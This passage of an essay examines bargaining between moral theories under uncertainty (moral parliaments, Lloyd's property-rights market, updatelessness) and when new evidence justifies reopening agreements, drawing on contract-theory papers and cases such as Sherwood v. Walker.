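If Jenny treats these as separate decisions, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each, which has an expected value of 0 on both theories. If she treats them as one decision, she lets the two die and reduces extinction risk, which is worth 9 on each theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. Jenny can't plan her whole life as a single decision, but any smaller grouping of her choices seems arbitrary. The loss from deciding separately resembles the loss A and B suffer by waiting for the coin.

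### Tom and Eve

In 2014, Wei Dai described a puzzle about deals of this kind. Tom is a utilitarian who cares about people in the far future as much as people today, and Eve cares about herself. They think it equally likely that the universe can support a vast amount of life and computation or a comparatively small amount. They agree that Tom will pay Eve $1 million if the universe is small and Eve will pay Tom $100,000 if it is vast.

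Eve expects to gain

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $100,000 = $450,000.

Tom expects to lose the same amount of money, but he cares about how much good it does. If a dollar does more than ten times as much good in a vast universe as in a small one, he gains from the deal too.

Suppose Carol has some credence in Tom's outlook and some in Eve's. If she had set up her parliament while she still thought the universe might be vast, Tom's delegates would have traded away their votes in a small universe for more votes in a vast one. Dai thought that our universe could support only about 10¹²⁰ steps of computation, which counts as small by this standard. Under that deal, Eve's delegates should now control the parliament, and Carol should stop caring about the far future. But even a universe this small has room for an enormous number of future people. Dai still cared about them, and asked whether he should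 behave as if his delegates had made the deal.

Banning such trades creates a problem, as Dai pointed out, because Carol would then sometimes choose an option that some of her theories rank below an available alternative and none ranks above it.

One commenter suggested that the parliament should agree on a goal that covers whatever Carol might discover, rather than hand over votes unconditionally. But Tom and Eve's deal is already conditional on what they discover, and both gain from the condition. Another commenter noted that a parliament that makes one decision at a time misses trades between early and late decisions. Settling everything at once avoids this, but such a parliament is very hard to use and also needs a rule for what happens if Carol changes her mind about ethics. The commenter's best suggestion was a plan with a branch for every way her credences might change, with each branch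 weighted by its probability.

Dai returned to the puzzle in *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018). He repeated that the utilitarian part of a person might consider it rational to act as though the deal had taken place, but added, without giving reasons, that a utilitarian "may not buy that argument". He then suggested that a utilitarian disappointed by the size of our universe might look for ways to affect larger ones, for example if ours were a simulation inside one of them.

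### Giving each theory its own property

Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (2022), proposes a market in place of a parliament. A person divides her resources among moral theories in proportion to her credence in each. She spends each share as its theory recommends, and the theories can make contracts with each other when both sides gain. Carol's theories have nothing to trade, so she gives 60 per cent of her money to the poor and 40 per cent to future generations, in line with her credences. If she maximised expected choiceworthiness instead, and each cause did five times as much good per dollar as the other according to its own theory, she would give everything to the poor.

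When several contracts would benefit both theories, Lloyd needs a rule for choosing one. He considers all the Pareto optimal outcomes that leave no theory worse off than it would be without a contract. An outcome's score under each theory is the fraction of these outcomes that the theory ranks no higher than it. His rule selects the outcome whose lowest score across the theories is highest. If the outcomes lie along a line and the theories rank them in opposite orders, this is the midpoint.

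Lloyd's *Priorities* case shows what the theories gain from contracts about the future. A person has equal credence in theories T1 and T2. She has 100 units of a resource to spend now on goods D and E, and will have another 100 to spend later on E and F. T1 values a unit of D at 10, E at 2 and F at 1. T2 values D at 1, E at 2 and F at 10. Without a contract, T1 spends its shares on 50 D now and 50 E later, while T2 buys 50 E now and 50 F later. Each gets

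500 + 200 + 50 = 750.

But T2 can agree to buy D now if T1 agrees to buy F later. The person then buys 100 D and 100 F, and each theory gets 1,000 + 100 = 1,100.

Suppose the person ignores the contract and doesn't buy 100 D. Lloyd says that she should still buy 100 F later. He argues that T1 received its share of the bargain, because it determined what she *ought* to buy, even if she didn't buy it. Two people would hardly accept this. If A never received her 10 after heads, she wouldn't think that B had kept his side of the deal merely because he ought to have let her have it.

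### Insurance against good fortune

Lloyd's *Risk* case adds uncertainty. A person again has 100 units to spend now, but has only a 20 per cent chance of receiving another 100 later. She can spend the first 100 on goods G and H, and the second on I and J. The values per unit are:

| | G | H | I | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −16 |
| T2 | 1 | 2 | −6 | 1 |

J is very bad according to T1, but T2 would buy it if the extra resources arrived. In effect, T2 sells T1 insurance against this. T1 agrees to spend its 50 units on H now, and in return T2 agrees to spend about 25 of its later units on I instead of J. If the extra resources arrive, the person will buy 75.21 units of I and 24.79 of J. The contract raises T1's expected utility from 0 to 35.71 and T2's from 100 to 114.71.

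Suppose the extra resources do arrive. Lloyd calls keeping the contract and buying 75.21 I the Obvious Response. He prefers the Nonobvious Response, which follows the contract the theories would have made at the start if they had known what the person knows now. If they had known that the resources would arrive, they would have agreed on 55.04 I and 44.96 J. This contract is less favourable to T1 because T2 would have demanded more in return for insuring against something certain to happen.

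Lloyd argues that T1 shouldn't benefit from the person's earlier ignorance, and that "the dead hand of her past evidence" shouldn't govern her. His rule also answers Dai's puzzle. If everyone had known that the universe was small, Tom's delegates wouldn't have traded their votes in a small universe for votes in a vast one, so Carol can keep caring about the far future in proportion to her credence in Tom's outlook.

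But the rule is bad for T1, which has already given up 50 units of utility by buying H in return for insurance. If the extra resources arrive, T1 gets about 5 more units of I and 5 fewer of J than it would have without a contract, a change worth 85.7. The chance of this is 20 per cent, so the expected benefit is only 17.1. A contract that the person later revises therefore has an expected value of −32.9 for T1, compared with 0 for no contract.

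A home insurer could similarly argue after a fire that it should pay out much less, because it would have charged a much higher premium had it known the house would burn down. Nobody would buy insurance if insurers could reduce their payouts this way.

Lloyd avoids this result by assuming that the theories believe the person will enforce any contract about later choices. He says this doesn't conflict with his rule, because the calculation that determined what she should do at the first stage is out of date by the second. The instructions at each stage are consistent with this explanation, but the theories sign contracts only because they falsely believe she will enforce them.

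If T1 knew about the rule, it would keep its 50 units of G. It would still get the 55.04 I later, because the rule depends on what the theories would have agreed and not on what they did. The results, as the theories would judge them at the start, are:

| Arrangement | T1 expects | T2 expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No contract | 0 | 100 |
| Contract that the person keeps | 35.7 | 114.7 |
| Contract that she unexpectedly revises | −32.9 | 142.9 |
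| Revision that both theories foresee | 17.1 | 92.9 |

Both theories do better with a contract that the person will keep than with a revision that they foresee.

### The coin inside one head

Lloyd's rule has the same effect in the coin example. Let A and B now be two theories in which Carol has equal credence. When a choice can't be divided, Lloyd gives each theory a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals Carol's credence in that theory, and the winner decides. With equal credences, these lotteries give the theories the same results as late bargaining gave the two people, so both gain by agreeing before the toss to the policy worth 5 to each. But once the coin lands, Carol must ask what the theories would have agreed to had they known the result. Whether it was heads or tails, they would have found no contract that both preferred to the lottery. If Carol always follows the rule, the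 expected value for each theory is 3 instead of 5.

It may not matter if a theory loses 2 units, because a theory can't suffer or feel cheated. When B accepts 0 after heads, a person goes without something, but when theory B gets 0, Carol has only failed to do what that theory recommends. She hasn't promised the theory anything, and it hasn't relied on her.

The loss still matters to Carol because she wants to do what is right. Whichever theory is true, keeping the early bargain does more good in expectation than reopening it, by 5 to 3. So before the toss, she can know that keeping the bargain is better without knowing which theory is true or comparing their units. After heads, keeping it adds 5 by theory A's measure and subtracts 1 by theory B's. To compare these, she needs a rate of exchange between the theories' units, which she wanted to avoid by bargaining.

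B had to worry that A might not accept 0 after tails. Carol doesn't have this problem because she carries out both halves of the bargain. If she is the sort of person who keeps it after heads, she can expect to keep it after tails too. An updateless agent in her position would therefore keep it.

The people affected by her choice may disagree. Suppose Carol stops helping future generations because Tom's delegates would have traded away their influence in a small universe. The future people in this universe gain nothing from what she would have done for people in a vast one. They didn't take part in the bargain, and Tom's delegates gambled with their interests much as the two guardians gambled with the children's cake. This seems a better reason to reject the bargain than the fact that Carol once had less evidence.

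Repetition would make early bargains less risky for Carol's theories, as it did for A and B, but the size of the universe is a single draw, so no other draws can offset a bad result.

### When she changes her mind about morality

Lloyd applies the same rule when Carol learns something that changes her confidence in a theory. If she comes to doubt T1, it should lose some of its rights under earlier contracts. To decide what to do now, she imagines that she has always had her present credences as well as her present evidence, and works out which contracts the theories would have made throughout her life.

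In *Priorities*, suppose the person has bought 100 D and her credence in T2 then falls from 50 to 10 per cent. Under the old contract, she must spend all of the second 100 units on F. If she ignores it and divides the new resources by credence, she buys only 10 F. Under Lloyd's rule, she imagines that T2 always owned a tenth of the resources. Its 10 units at the first stage would still have been worth more to T1 than to T2, and T1 would have bought them with units from the second stage. Under the contracts that benefit both theories, she buys between 11.25 and 90 units of F. The midpoint is about 51, roughly half of the 100 units that T2 was due under the old contract.

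Revising the contract is easier to defend here than in *Risk*. When the extra resources arrive in *Risk*, the person learns nothing about whether T1 is true, and T1's original reasons for insurance still apply. But if she now thinks T2 is probably false, she has less reason to follow it, whatever she once thought she owed it. By contrast, a bargain between two people doesn't usually lapse because one of them turns out to have bad values.

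Theories can also bargain over whether to look for moral evidence. Lloyd imagines a person with equal credence in T1 and T2 who can pay an infallible oracle to tell her which is true. She has 100 units to spend. T1 values a unit of X at 10, Y at 9 and Z at −10, and T2 has the same values with X and Z reversed. Without the oracle, the theories agree that she should buy only Y, and each gets 900. With the oracle, she buys the true theory's favourite good, and that theory gets 1,000 less the oracle's fee. Each theory is certain that it is true, so both favour consulting the oracle if the fee is below 100.

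This looks like Alice and Bob's bet on the cake, since the theories agree only because each expects to win, and the loser will get −1,000 before the fee. But here the oracle reveals which theory is true, so Carol has no reason to care how badly she does by the standards of the false one. She can be glad she consulted the oracle, whatever the answer. An onlooker who cared about both Alice and Bob couldn't dismiss the loser this way.

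### Bargaining over the plans one can make

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025), Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant develop the market idea into what they call the Moral Marketplace Theory. It grew partly out of Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), which described bargaining between agents who represent a person's moral theories. The new theory keeps Lloyd's division of resources by credence but uses the Nash solution to choose between contracts.

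Suppose Jane is torn between two moral theories. One implies that she should fund fertility treatment, because more happy people make the world better, and the other implies that she should fund contraception, because it is wrong to create people. If she gives half her savings to each cause, the effects cancel out. Malaria nets do some good according to both theories, so the theories' representatives agree to spend everything on nets.

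Kaczmarek and colleagues also answer the problem of small worlds with decisionism, the principle that a person's options at any moment are the plans she can decide on at that moment. Jenny can easily make her two choices together, so the theories should bargain over both and reach the outcome worth 9 to each. Nobody can decide on a complete plan for the rest of their life, so the theories don't have to bargain over one. Kaczmarek and colleagues are "cautiously optimistic" about this answer, though its details depend on what it takes to be able to decide on something. They quote Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's conclusion, in the 2024 published version of their paper, that the bargaining approach is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior to maximising expected choiceworthiness. In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had tentatively judged it inferior.

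Decisionism specifies how far ahead Carol should bargain. Before the toss, she can decide what to do after heads and what to do after tails, so her theories can agree on the policy worth 5 to each. But Kaczmarek and colleagues give no rule for what happens to that bargain once the coin has landed. If she treats the result as a new situation, she can plan only for the side that came up, and she loses the gain from bargaining before the toss.

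She could do even worse under one version of their theory, which avoids lotteries by choosing whichever option would have been most likely to win. Suppose Carol's credence in theory A is 60 per cent. Before the toss, both theories still rank the policy worth 5 to each of them above a lottery held after the toss. After tails, however, theory A's (2, 0) has a 60 per cent chance of winning against theory B's (0, 10), so Carol chooses (2, 0) if she decides afresh. She also chooses theory A's option after heads, so theory B never gets anything, even though after tails it had 10 units at stake and theory A had only 2.

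### Can an agreement that nobody made be binding?

Carol's parliament never met and Tom's delegates never sold their votes, so both agreements are hypothetical. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a general objection to relying on such agreements in *The Original Position* (1973), an essay on Rawls, where he wrote that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but nobody asked. On Tuesday you discover that it is valuable. A buyer can't make you sell it for $100 on Wednesday by pointing out that you would have done so on Monday.

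Dworkin accepted that an imaginary agreement can illustrate a good reason. If two poker players find that a card is missing, one might say that they would both have agreed in advance to abandon the hand. But the real reason to abandon it is fairness, which they could point out without mentioning an agreement.

This objection supports Carol if she refuses to honour the deal between Tom and Eve. But it applies equally to Lloyd's rule, which replaces the contract the theories would have made on yesterday's evidence with the one they would have made on today's. Both contracts are hypothetical, so Carol needs some other reason to prefer one to the other.

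Rawls later described his own imaginary agreement as a "device of representation". It shows what follows from excluding considerations that people already think irrelevant to justice, such as their own wealth or social class, but it doesn't bind anyone. Its results depend crucially on what is excluded. People who know their class can shape the rules in their own favour, which is a good reason to exclude that knowledge. It is less obvious why Carol should ignore the size of the universe, which affects how much good she can do.

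David Enoch defends a different role for hypothetical consent in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017). He argues that it can matter whether a person would have agreed to something, because this can show whether it fits their deepest commitments. For example, a surgeon treating an unconscious patient has reason to ask what the patient would have wanted. Dai still cared about the far future after working out that his delegates would have traded it away, which suggests that the deal didn't fit his deepest commitments.

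An updateless agent doesn't need any of these defences, because she uses the imaginary contract only to work out which policy was best according to her prior. If Carol doesn't already accept that way of choosing, the contract gives her no additional reason to accept it.

Carol could instead make a real plan before she learns the facts, and write it down. Dworkin's objection would no longer apply, but only she could enforce the plan or set it aside. Hobbes thought this made such commitments empty, because "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound". B, by contrast, needs A's consent to get out of their agreement after heads.

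## Which kinds of new evidence justify reopening an agreement?

A and B could have listed in their agreement the events that would allow either of them to demand a new bargain. Most agreements have a short list or none, so when something unexpected happens, the parties have to work out what they would have listed. This suggests that new evidence justifies reopening an agreement if, at the time of signing, both parties would have accepted a rule that reopens it on evidence of that kind.

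B can't meet this criterion just by wanting a new bargain now. Both parties would have refused a rule that reopens the coin agreement after either result, since they would lose everything they gain by agreeing early. A would have refused a rule that reopens it only after heads, since she would do better to wait for the toss. A rule that favours one party can still meet the criterion if that party would have offered the other better terms elsewhere in return.

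The criterion depends on a hypothetical question, but Dworkin's objection is weaker here because A and B have a real contract and the question only fills a gap in it.

### Risks the parties have already priced

The easiest case is an event that the parties foresaw and allowed for in their terms, which does not justify reopening. Suppose a buyer and a seller of coal agree on a fixed price of 50 a tonne, when the market price is equally likely to be 30 or 70. If the buyer can reopen the contract whenever the market price is 30, the seller gets 30 or 50, an average of 40. To average 50, she would have to set the contract price at 70. The buyer would then pay 30 or 70, as if there were no contract, so the right to reopen removes the protection that both wanted.

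The Seventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ruled on a contract like this in *Northern Indiana Public Service Co. v. Carbon County Coal Co* (1986). An electricity company wanted an assured supply of low-sulphur coal, so it guaranteed both the price and the quantity for 20 years. It later found that buying electricity cost less than generating it from that coal, and it stopped accepting deliveries. It lost the case. If coal had become scarce, the company would have kept the benefit of the old price. Bob's lost bet on the colour of the cake fails the criterion for the same reason.

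Some terms look unfair after the event because one side paid for them earlier. Suppose a failed delivery would cost a buyer 100, the chance of failure is 5 per cent, and the contract sets damages of 300. The buyer may have paid 10 more for the goods to get the extra 200 in damages, since a 5 per cent chance of 200 is worth 10. If so, the 200 looks like a windfall when the delivery fails, but a court that awards only 100 lets the seller keep the 10 without providing the protection.

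Stone (2024) sets out this argument in *Putting Freedom of Contract in its Place* and explains why she thinks it is incomplete. Common law courts call such clauses penalties and refuse to enforce them. Some theorists want courts to enforce whatever well-informed parties freely agree to. Stone doesn't dispute that this could increase total welfare, but she denies that free agreement alone makes the result just. In her view, an agreement changes what the parties owe each other only if it expresses a plausible view of justice between them, and people who break their contracts shouldn't decide what response is just.

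The criterion depends only on what the parties would have accepted, so it favours enforcing the clause. Stone's objection is a reason for an outside judge to be more demanding, but it is less convincing coming from a seller who has kept the extra 10.

### When both parties want a change

If both parties want to change the agreement, often nobody can object. For example, if a new option worth (11, 1) appears after heads, both A and B prefer it to (10, 0), and a merged agent that maximises the sum will choose it without a new bargain. But sometimes an agreement works only because the parties expect to keep terms that both will later want to drop.

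Suppose an owner hires a grower to tend a field. The harvest is worth 20 if it is good and nothing if it is bad. It is 75 per cent likely to be good if the grower takes care and 25 per cent likely if he doesn't. The owner can't see whether the grower takes care. The grower's utility is the square root of his pay, minus 0.9 if he takes care. The contract pays him 9 after a good harvest and 1 after a bad one.

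If he takes care, he expects

0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 − 0.9 = 1.6,

and if he doesn't, he expects 1.5. He therefore takes care, and the owner expects 15 − 7 = 8.

Once the grower has done the work, but before the harvest, he and the owner would both like to change the contract. The grower's uncertain pay has an expected utility of 2.5, the same as a fixed payment of 6.25, and it costs the owner 7 on average. A fixed payment of 6.5 would therefore be better for both. The risk has already made the grower take care, so it no longer has a purpose.

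But if the grower expects this offer, he won't take care, because he will get 6.5 either way. The owner will then lose 1.5 on average. An owner who foresees this might offer a fixed payment of 2 from the start and accept that the grower will be careless. The grower's utility is then 1.41 and the owner expects 3, so both are worse off than with the contract they couldn't stick to. So before the work starts, both would refuse a rule that lets them revise the pay by consent.

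*Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1990) studies contracts that the parties can change at this stage. It finds that the best such contract has the worker choose his effort at random, because if the owner were certain that he had worked hard, she would always offer to remove the risk.

*Renegotiation and Information Revelation over Time* (Dewatripont, 1989) describes a similar difficulty in labour contracts when a firm knows more than its workers about the state of the business. If a contract requires the firm to cut jobs whenever it claims that business is bad, the firm has less reason to make that claim falsely. But once the firm has made the claim, both sides may gain by restoring the jobs. If the firm expects this to happen, the contract does less to discourage false claims.

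Parties may also have to renegotiate because they couldn't describe in advance what they wanted. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what to do in every relevant event. Suppose a supplier can spend 6 on a machine that will make a future product worth 10 more, but nobody can yet describe the product well enough to set a price. If the parties later split the 10 equally, the supplier gets only 5 for an investment of 6, so he doesn't buy the machine and they lose a net gain of 4. This is the hold-up problem. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1988) showed how it can lead both buyers and sellers to invest too little.

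### Waste that keeps people honest

A party may also have private information that the agreement depends on. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1992), in *Multidimensional Bargains and the Desirability of Ex Post Inefficiency*, showed that the best way to get honest reports usually involves outcomes that both parties would later want to change.

One of their examples involves dividing food and sports gear between two people, one of whom privately learns how much she wants them. Here is a simplified version. A and B have a hamper of food and a box of gear, and can divide either in any proportion. A is equally likely to be keen or indifferent, and only she will find out which. The values are:

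| | All the food | All the gear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, if keen | 10 | 8 |
| A, if indifferent | 2 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 7 |

If A's tastes were visible, a merged agent that maximised the sum would give her everything when she was keen and nothing otherwise. But it has to rely on what she says, and an indifferent A would claim to be keen to get the food. A better agreement gives A only the gear if she says she is keen and nothing if she says she isn't, so she gains nothing by lying. Before she learns her tastes, this agreement is worth 4 to her and 11.5 to B.

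If A honestly claims to be keen, she gets the gear and B gets the food. Both would then gain if A swapped all her gear for 85 per cent of the food, since her utility would rise from 8 to 8.5 and B's from 8 to 8.2. But if she expects this swap, she will claim to be keen even when she is indifferent, because 85 per cent of the food is still worth 1.7 to her. B then gets 8.2 whatever her tastes are. To get back to 11.5, he could ignore her claim and insist on giving her a fixed 44 per cent of the food, but this would be worth only 2.6 to her on average.

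The agreement has to withhold the food from a keen A because the food would tempt an indifferent A to lie. Pratt and Zeckhauser prove that this kind of waste is normally part of the best agreement whenever the ideal division would give someone a reason to lie. They conclude that the parties need binding commitments not to make a new contract afterwards. As a possible example, they mention professors who teach less than they would be willing to and earn less than they would like.

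This limits the earlier result about using one weight in every game, which assumed that the merged agent could see which game it was in. If the agent has to ask the parties instead, it may need to follow a policy that doesn't maximise the weighted sum in each case, and refuse when both parties ask it to do better. This is hard to arrange if the two of them can also dismiss the agent.

### Possibilities nobody thought of

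Suppose the coin lands on its edge, which neither A nor B had considered, and they can now choose (50, 0), (0, 40) or a lottery between them. An agreement that listed only heads and tails would not cover this case. A negotiated utility function still ranks the options, because it applies to any outcome with known utilities. An agent that maximises the unweighted sum would therefore give A the 50. B can reasonably object that he never agreed to those weights for prizes of that size.

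It is hard to say whether they would have accepted a rule that reopens the agreement in this case. They could have considered a general rule for anything they hadn't thought of, but they would have had little idea of its value. If they had thought of the edge, their agreement would have depended on how likely they considered it. We can't take that probability from their real beliefs, because they had none about the edge. If they had bargained over whole policies by the Nash rule, A would still get the 50 for certain if the probability were below about 2.4 per cent. At 10 per cent, she would get it with a probability of only 61 per cent, and B would otherwise get his 40.

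In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) propose that a single agent committed to a plan should reconsider it when it becomes aware of a new possibility. The agent works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had known of that possibility. It then follows whichever plan would have been best by that prior, so long as the plan is consistent with what it has already done. They call an agent closed-minded if it sticks to its old plan regardless.

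One example is a game of Chicken against an opponent who moves first and can predict the agent's whole plan. The agent gets 0 if she stands firm and the opponent gives way, −1 if she gives way and the opponent stands firm, and −10 if they collide. At first she can imagine only opponents who respond sensibly to their predictions. She therefore plans to stand firm whatever happens, and expects the opponent to foresee this and give way.

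Instead, the opponent stands firm. It now occurs to her that some opponents might always do so. Let c be the prior probability she should have given to such an opponent. Standing firm would have been worth −10c, and a plan to give way to anyone who stood firm would have been worth −1. A closed-minded agent stands firm and collides. An open-minded agent gives way if c is above 10 per cent. For example, if she thinks she should have treated the two types as equally likely, she compares −5 with −1 and gives way.

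The agent changes only her prior. She doesn't use the opponent's move as evidence about which type she is facing, as she would in ordinary updating. For A and B, this would mean working out what they would have agreed to if they had always known that the coin could land on its edge, without giving extra weight to the fact that it did.

A sensible opponent can, however, exploit an open-minded agent. He stands firm because he foresees that she will then think of the stubborn type and give way, which leaves her with −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both avoid such exploitation and do what is best by its revised prior. They prefer following the revised prior, since an agent that had known about stubborn opponents from the start would have made the same choice.

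A commenter on *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that a commitment loses its value if the agent can revoke it. Another pointed out that people could race to adopt outlandish strategies so that others would become aware of them and yield. The reply was that opponents can exploit the agent only by making it aware of things it would have wanted to know from the start. This is a fair answer if the new prior is sound, but an opponent who chooses which possibilities to bring up may also influence how likely they seem.

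There is no accepted method for setting the new prior either. One proposal is to make room for the new possibility by scaling down the probabilities of the old ones, keeping their ratios the same. But the new possibility can be a reason to change those ratios. Macé and colleagues assume the agent already has some method and leave open what it should be.

A losing party also has a reason to look for possibilities that nobody mentioned. A and B could reduce this temptation by agreeing in advance on a procedure for unforeseen events, such as an arbitrator who must keep the original weights unless the new stakes are far outside the range A and B discussed. They can judge the procedure before they know whom it will help, even though they can't list the events.

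### Hidden evidence and false reports

If A secretly looked at the coin before signing and saw heads, B's 0 didn't result from a risk he accepted. Before A looked, both parties would have accepted a rule against secretly looking, because a careful B won't sign without one.

Reopening alone isn't enough to deter her. She gets 5 if she tells B what she saw, and 10 if she says nothing and he never finds out. Let k be the probability that he finds out. If the only consequence is a new bargain, keeping quiet is worth

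10(1 − k) + 5k,

which is more than 5 unless she is certain to be caught. If she has to forfeit her prize when caught, keeping quiet is worth only 10(1 − k), and she does better to be honest if k is above one half.

The rule will sometimes reopen an honest agreement, because a party who has lost has a reason to accuse the other falsely. This is tolerable if it happens rarely. If false accusations led to a new bargain in 10 per cent of honest agreements, each party's expected utility would fall from 5 to 4.8.

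Private evidence is also a problem for Critch and Russell's theorem, under which whoever predicts the facts better gets more weight. If Bob had already seen that the cake was green, his prediction would be perfect and he would win the whole cake. But if Alice had known he had looked, she would have treated his opinion as evidence and refused to bet. Critch suggests that someone in her position might give up some control over the machine in return for the other party's information. This would also reward Bob for gathering evidence, which he would have little reason to do if he had to share it for nothing.

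Critch also points out that parties may exaggerate what they could get without an agreement. If A and B are dividing 10 units of utility and would each get 0 without a deal, the Nash rule gives each of them 5. If A falsely convinces B that she could get 4 elsewhere, the rule gives A 7. Parties might also misrepresent their beliefs to make it seem that the machine's decisions affect them more.

Once the parties have fixed the scales and weights, lying about utility can be even more profitable. If B claims that each of his prizes is worth six times its true value, the merged agent will count his 2 after heads as 12 and prefer it to A's 10. B then expects 6 and A gets nothing. A rule that reopens the agreement on proof of such a lie is easy to justify, but proof will be scarce because nobody else can observe how much B likes a prize. It can therefore be worth designing the agreement to encourage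 honesty from the start, even if that wastes some value, as Pratt and Zeckhauser recommend.

### Wrong numbers and new tastes

A number can also be wrong by accident. Suppose A's large prize is worth only 1 to her, but someone wrote down 10. Changing the 10 to 1 corrects the agreement, because the merged agent will then maximise the function the parties intended. Both would have accepted a rule allowing this, since a recording error could hurt either of them.

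A correction can still have large effects. With equal weights and the correct figure, the agent will prefer B's 2 to A's 1 after heads, and B's 10 to A's 2 after tails. A will never get anything, and she would not have signed on those terms. If the parties chose the weights because of the wrong figure, they need to bargain over them again using the correct one. If A's prize after heads was really worth 8, the agent would choose the same outcomes as before, and the parties could just correct the record.

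If A's preferences have changed since she signed, the original number was right. Using her new preferences replaces the agreed function with another one, even if the weights stay the same. Whether the parties would have accepted a rule allowing this depends on how the change affects the other party. If the agent was going to buy A a piano and she now wants a cello at the same price, B loses nothing by letting her switch, and both parties would want that flexibility for themselves.

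But suppose B comes to care six times as much about his small prize. If the agent adopts his new utility function, it will give him the prize after heads, because his prize now counts for 12 and A's for 10. A then gets nothing whether the coin lands heads or tails, although nothing about her has changed. She would have refused a rule that lets B's claim grow with his desires, particularly if he could cultivate those desires or pretend to have them. The parties could instead agree that each may revise what they want, but limit how much each can claim from the other.

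Macé and colleagues leave open whether an open-minded agent should treat its values the same way. Carol had a reason to revise her bargains when her confidence in a moral theory fell, because she thought her new view was more likely to be right. But A's new taste for the cello is no more accurate than her old taste for the piano.

### Mistakes in contract law

Courts have to decide similar questions when a contract doesn't cover what happened. In 1886, the Walkers, who bred cattle in Michigan, agreed to sell a cow called Rose 2d of Aberlone to Theodore Sherwood for five and a half cents a pound, and he later offered them $80 in payment. The Walkers thought she was barren. If she could breed, she would be worth between $750 and $1,000. Before Sherwood collected her, they learned that she was probably pregnant and refused to let her go.

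In *Sherwood v. Walker* (1887), Judge Morse held for the majority that the sellers of a cow could cancel the sale if both sides had mistakenly believed she was barren. He distinguished mistakes about the substance of the thing sold from mistakes about its qualities. A buyer must still pay for a horse that both sides wrongly thought was healthy, but a barren cow is "substantially a different creature than a breeding one". Morse called it a close question, and it is hard to see why an unhealthy horse isn't also a different creature from a healthy one.

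The price is more helpful, because Morse put the cow's value at no more than $80 if she was barren, and at that price Sherwood paid nothing for the chance that she could breed. If both sides had thought that chance was 10 per cent, it would have been worth at least $67, and the Walkers would have asked nearly $150. They would therefore have accepted a rule that cancelled the sale if she could breed, and Sherwood would have lost nothing he had paid for.

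The dissenting judge thought that the banker had bought the cow because he believed she could be made to breed. The Walkers had said only that their cattle were probably barren. The judge compared the case to an owner who thinks his horse is slow and sells it for $300 to a buyer who thinks it is faster. If the horse turns out to be worth $20,000, the seller can't have it back.

Both opinions fit the criterion, because the judges disagreed about what the parties had in mind. If the Walkers and the banker assumed that the cow was barren, neither had allowed for her pregnancy. If they knew that she might breed, they had gambled on it and the Walkers lost. Morse also left open a third possibility, that the banker had discovered the truth and hidden it, which would have justified cancelling the sale whatever the price.

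### Who should bear a risk that nobody assigned?

Other doctrines deal with events that happen after signing or obstacles that the parties discover only during the work. US courts at first excused people only when performance was impossible, but later also excused them when it was impracticable (Wirtz, 2012). In the leading case, a contractor had agreed to extract earth and gravel from a site and unexpectedly reached the water table.

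In *Impossibility and Related Doctrines in Contract Law*, an influential economic analysis, Posner and Rosenfield (1977) argued that if a contract doesn't assign a risk, courts should assign it to the party who could have avoided it or insured against it most cheaply, because rational parties would have done the same.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a fire will destroy goods worth 1,000 before delivery. The seller can prevent this by spending 20, while the buyer can do nothing. If the buyer bears the risk, he expects to lose 50. If the seller bears it, she spends the 20 and they save 30 between them. If the price is also 35 higher, each is 15 better off. Both would therefore have accepted a rule that puts the risk on the seller.

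This is the same criterion applied to who should bear a loss, and it can also conflict with Morse's decision. The Walkers bred cattle and had the cow on their farm, so they could find out whether she was pregnant more easily than a banker could. On Posner and Rosenfield's reasoning, that is a reason to make them bear the cost of their mistake, which would also give breeders more reason to check before they sell. Their reasoning suggests that the parties should have made the sellers responsible for the risk that she was pregnant, even though the price suggests that they didn't sell the chance of a calf.

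In a review of the debate for Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, Shawn Bayern doubts that costs alone are enough to predict what parties would have wanted, since they may care about other things. He also cites Mel Eisenberg's objection that courts probably couldn't apply the rule. A judge would have to work out, years later, what each side could have done about the risk and at what cost.

Benoliel (2020), in *The Impossibility Doctrine in Commercial Contracts*, tested the prediction on 1,926 contracts that companies disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Bayern, most of the contracts left the ordinary legal doctrine in place, and none of the others explicitly adopted Posner and Rosenfield's rule of assigning the risk to whoever could bear it most cheaply.

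The companies may have kept the ordinary doctrine without preferring it, because drafting a replacement takes time and the event might never happen. But these were sophisticated firms that could have written the economists' rule if they had wanted it. Their contracts suggest that the rule that looks best in theory may not be the one the parties would have accepted.
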